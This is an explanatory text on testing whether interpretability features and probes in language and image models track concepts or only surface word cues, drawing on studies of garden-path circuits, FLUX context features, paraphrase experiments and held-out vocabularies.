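Changing a sentence's structure can vary the concept while keeping nearly all the words. A garden-path sentence leads the reader to expect one structure and then turns out to have another. After "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop makes the song the thing he knew, while "was too long" makes it the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, traced how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B resolve such ambiguities. They mainly sought to explain the difference between two next-token probabilities, such as those of a full stop and "was".

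For each ambiguous sentence, they wrote two versions, each with a different verb. "The guitarist wrote the song" allows only the first reading, and "The guitarist said the song" only the second. Both models shifted their predictions in the right direction. The two versions keep the nouns and change the structure, so comparing them is close to comparing a text that has both the cues and the concept with one that has only the cues. But the verb is itself a cue, so a model that had memorised which verbs take an object could make the same shift.

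The Pythia circuits contained 155 features for this type of sentence and 65 for another type, such as "After the politician signed the bill". Most of the features were word detectors in the embedding or the first two layers. One fired only on "the" and still affected the prediction, although the word doesn't help to choose between the readings. In the later layers, Hanna and Mueller found features for the subjects of clauses, for objects and for the ends of subordinate clauses. So the circuits mixed syntax, shallow heuristics and some features that they couldn't interpret.

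Changing the syntactic features reversed Pythia's preference in both types of sentence. For sentences like the one about the politician, Hanna and Mueller switched on the subject features and switched off the object features at the last noun, and made a similar change to the clause features. For sentences like the one about the guitarist, they did the opposite. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. They had found the circuits with 24 sentences of each type, and they got the same results with about 7,950 of each.

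The larger test shows that the features have the same effect on predictions when the vocabulary changes. It doesn't show that they fire in the right places in the new sentences, because the researchers set the activations themselves. A feature that normally fires on any noun after "knew" or "said" could pass this test as easily as one that represents subjects. Telling them apart would require measuring the features' natural activations on verbs that were not in the original 24 sentences.

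The reversal is less impressive in one of the two cases for Gemma. The probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to about one in a billion. The order changed as predicted, but Hanna and Mueller note that other continuations had probably become more likely than either. The circuits are also incomplete. Pythia's had a faithfulness of 0.20 for the guitarist type and 3.48 for the politician type, probably because the politician circuit lacked many features that favour the initial reading.

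Hanna and Mueller also used probes as targets, though only in an appendix. They trained small neural networks to predict the grammatical relation between two words from their activations, then traced the difference in probability between two relations. For each layer, they took the probe's top features, matching the number in the next-token circuit, and calculated what share of the circuit's features was among them. The share was 0.6–0.8 at the embedding and 0.35–0.45 in layers 3 and 4, compared with almost 0 for random features.

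They conclude that the same features are responsible in both cases. This holds for many features, but the agreement is strongest at the embedding, where features detect words. In the layers with the syntactic features, more than half of the circuit's features were missing from the probe's set. The probe is also nonlinear, so the result may not apply to linear probes.

Evidence that a feature represents syntax in one task is not evidence that the model uses it in another. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after garden-path sentences. It answered 83.3% of them correctly for one type of sentence and 70.9% for the other. Yet the circuits for these answers shared almost no features with the circuits for predicting the next word. The top features in the answer circuits included some that fire on phrases like "Of course" and promote "Yes".

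### Context features in an image generator

A feature can also influence a concept without firing on the words that name it. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model that processes the prompt and the image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. Each circuit graph explains the activation of one feature inside the model, rather than the output of a probe or the finished image.

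For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the researchers started from a feature that fires on "baseball bat". This feature and four earlier ones that fire on the same tokens are the concept features. The context features are the five most influential text features in the same graph that do not fire on those tokens. The researchers describe these as firing on "baseball", "batter", "hand" and "glove". Since "baseball" is part of the concept's name, the two sets may not be as cleanly separated as the definition suggests.

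They multiplied the activations in each set by −15, a much stronger intervention than setting them to zero. They tested this on 16 prompts with three random seeds each. Three annotators judged the images without knowing which features had changed.

| Features suppressed | Shape kept, but no longer a baseball bat | Object replaced or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

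Suppressing the context features typically left a plain wooden stick, while suppressing the concept features often produced another object, such as a ball. When both sets were suppressed, only 2.1% of images still showed a recognizable bat. A method that selects features by their activation on "baseball bat" would have missed the context features.

The same context features also worked in the other direction. Given the prompt "a bat", the model drew the animal. When the researchers amplified the context features on ten ambiguous prompts, baseball appeared in 33% of images at the lower strength and 70% at the higher one.

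All the prompts in the suppression experiment contain "baseball bat", so they belong to the cell with both the cues and the concept. The experiment separates two groups of features but doesn't change the words. The amplification experiment comes closer to supplying the concept without its usual words, but it changes activations, not the text. Neither experiment rules out a longer word list as the explanation, because features for "batter" and "glove" are still features for baseball words and could be linked to the bat through learned associations between words.

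A different experiment in the study does include texts with cues but without the concept. When asked for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate, the model produced the requested colour in only 16.7% of images. In the graph for an image feature that fires on red areas, features on the words "stop sign" contributed positively and features for "white" negatively. Suppressing the red feature alone corrected a minority of the images. Suppressing it together with three of the associated text features corrected between 26 and 30 of the 30 images for each prompt. The red feature seems to represent redness in the image quite well, yet the name of an object can activate it when the prompt asks for another colour. So a feature can represent a concept and still be influenced by cue tokens.

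### Paraphrases within one language

Testing a gender or toxicity probe in English requires texts that keep the concept and change the words. Language models can easily generate thousands of paraphrases for this purpose, but a paraphrase can fail by changing the text too little or too much.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) has examples of both among the pairs of original and paraphrased texts it used to test the reliability of SAE features. One paraphrase changes "Former secretary of state" to "the ex-secretary of state" but keeps Hillary Clinton's name, the voters and the rally, so a detector for any of those words would pass the test. In another pair, the original gives Barack Obama credit for something, and the paraphrase is a disclaimer about the views of columnists. A feature for praise would be correct to stop firing on the second text.

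The study uses TopK SAEs, so even a good paraphrase can push a feature below the cutoff. In one example, a feature ranked 128th on the original text, apparently the last rank kept, and 205th on the paraphrase, although its activation differed only slightly. Researchers should therefore compare activations before the cutoff is applied, not only lists of active features.

A paraphrase also changes much more than the intended words. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments in which each rewrite targeted one feature. The table shows five of the features targeted most often. A change of 1 in the targeted feature would mean the rewrite removed it completely.

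| What the targeted feature responds to | Change in that feature | Change in other active features | Effect of ablation | Effect of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory phrases | 0.09 | 0.26 | +0.148 | +0.039 |
| Punctuation such as full stops and apostrophes | 0.01 | 0.22 | +0.374 | −0.122 |
| Opening quotation marks | 0.16 | 0.05 | +0.055 | −0.121 |
| Full stops at the end of sentences | 0.35 | 0.11 | −0.326 | −0.169 |
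| Words such as "important" and "clear" | 0.24 | 0.08 | +0.023 | −0.080 |

None of the rewrites came close to removing its target, and two changed the other features more than the target. For three of the five features, ablation and rewriting had effects of opposite sign. The clearest case is the punctuation feature, which the rewrite hardly changed, so the rewrite's effect of −0.122 must have come mostly from something else in the text.

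A drop in a gender probe's score after a paraphrase could reflect a new style, a different length or a missing fact as easily as the missing pronouns. A useful control is to paraphrase the same biography twice, once keeping the pronouns and once removing them. If both versions lower the score by 0.1, the paraphrasing itself is probably responsible, but if only the version without pronouns does, the score depends on the pronouns.

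Human readers can check whether the concept has survived, as described earlier for texts without pronouns. It helps to have several readers for each text and to mix in some originals and some texts that lack the concept, to see how often readers guess or overlook something. Results from Mazur and colleagues are a good reason not to rely entirely on a model for this check. In most of their experiments with three annotators, a vision-language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the baseball bat experiment, it agreed with them only 49% of the time, compared with 79% among the annotators. By the model's labels, suppressing the context features had the expected result in 37.5% of images, compared with 87.5% by the annotators' labels, mainly because the model still labeled many of the plain sticks as bats. The direction of the result was the same, but the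 model was least reliable at judging whether the concept was still there.

### Held-out vocabularies

A more systematic approach is to divide the cue words into two lists before the experiment starts. For gender, one list might contain pronouns and titles, and the other family words, first names and phrases like "gave birth". The researcher trains the probe and finds the circuit using texts that contain only words from the first list, then tests both on texts that contain only words from the second. For a feature or a whole probe, the result can be expressed as

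share retained = (score with new words − score with neither) / (score with old words − score with neither)

Suppose women's biographies average 0.40 with the old words and 0.30 with the new ones, and texts with neither the words nor the concept average 0.05. The share that remains after changing the words is then (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05) = 0.71. For a detector that responds only to the old words, the share would be about 0. The same calculation would work for the product reviews mentioned earlier, with "terrible" and "awful" on one list and descriptions of broken products on the other.

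A researcher who chooses the lists by hand may forget words, and related words on opposite lists can make the test too easy. If "mother" is on the old list and "mum" is on the new one, a feature may respond to both only because the model has learned that they are near-synonyms. Dividing the words by type partly avoids this. Swapping the two lists and repeating the experiment would show whether the result depends on which words came first.

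The main limitation is that words held out of the probe's training data still appear in the language model's. That data included "she", "mother" and "Alison", so a detector for a broad list of feminine words, like the one described earlier, would do well on any new list drawn from ordinary English.

Invented names can avoid this problem. For example, a researcher could compare "Velim is Tom's sister" with "Velim knows Tom's sister", each followed by "Velim moved to Leeds in 2010". Both texts contain the cue word "sister", and the model can't have learned the name's gender in advance, but only the first text implies that Velim is a woman. If a feature fires more strongly on the second "Velim" in the first text than in the other, it must depend on how the words relate, because a feature that detects "sister", or a copy of that word carried forward by attention, would respond to both texts.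 The researcher would still need many such pairs with different verbs, because the feature could be responding to "is" or "knows". The model would also have to be large enough to track who is whose sister.
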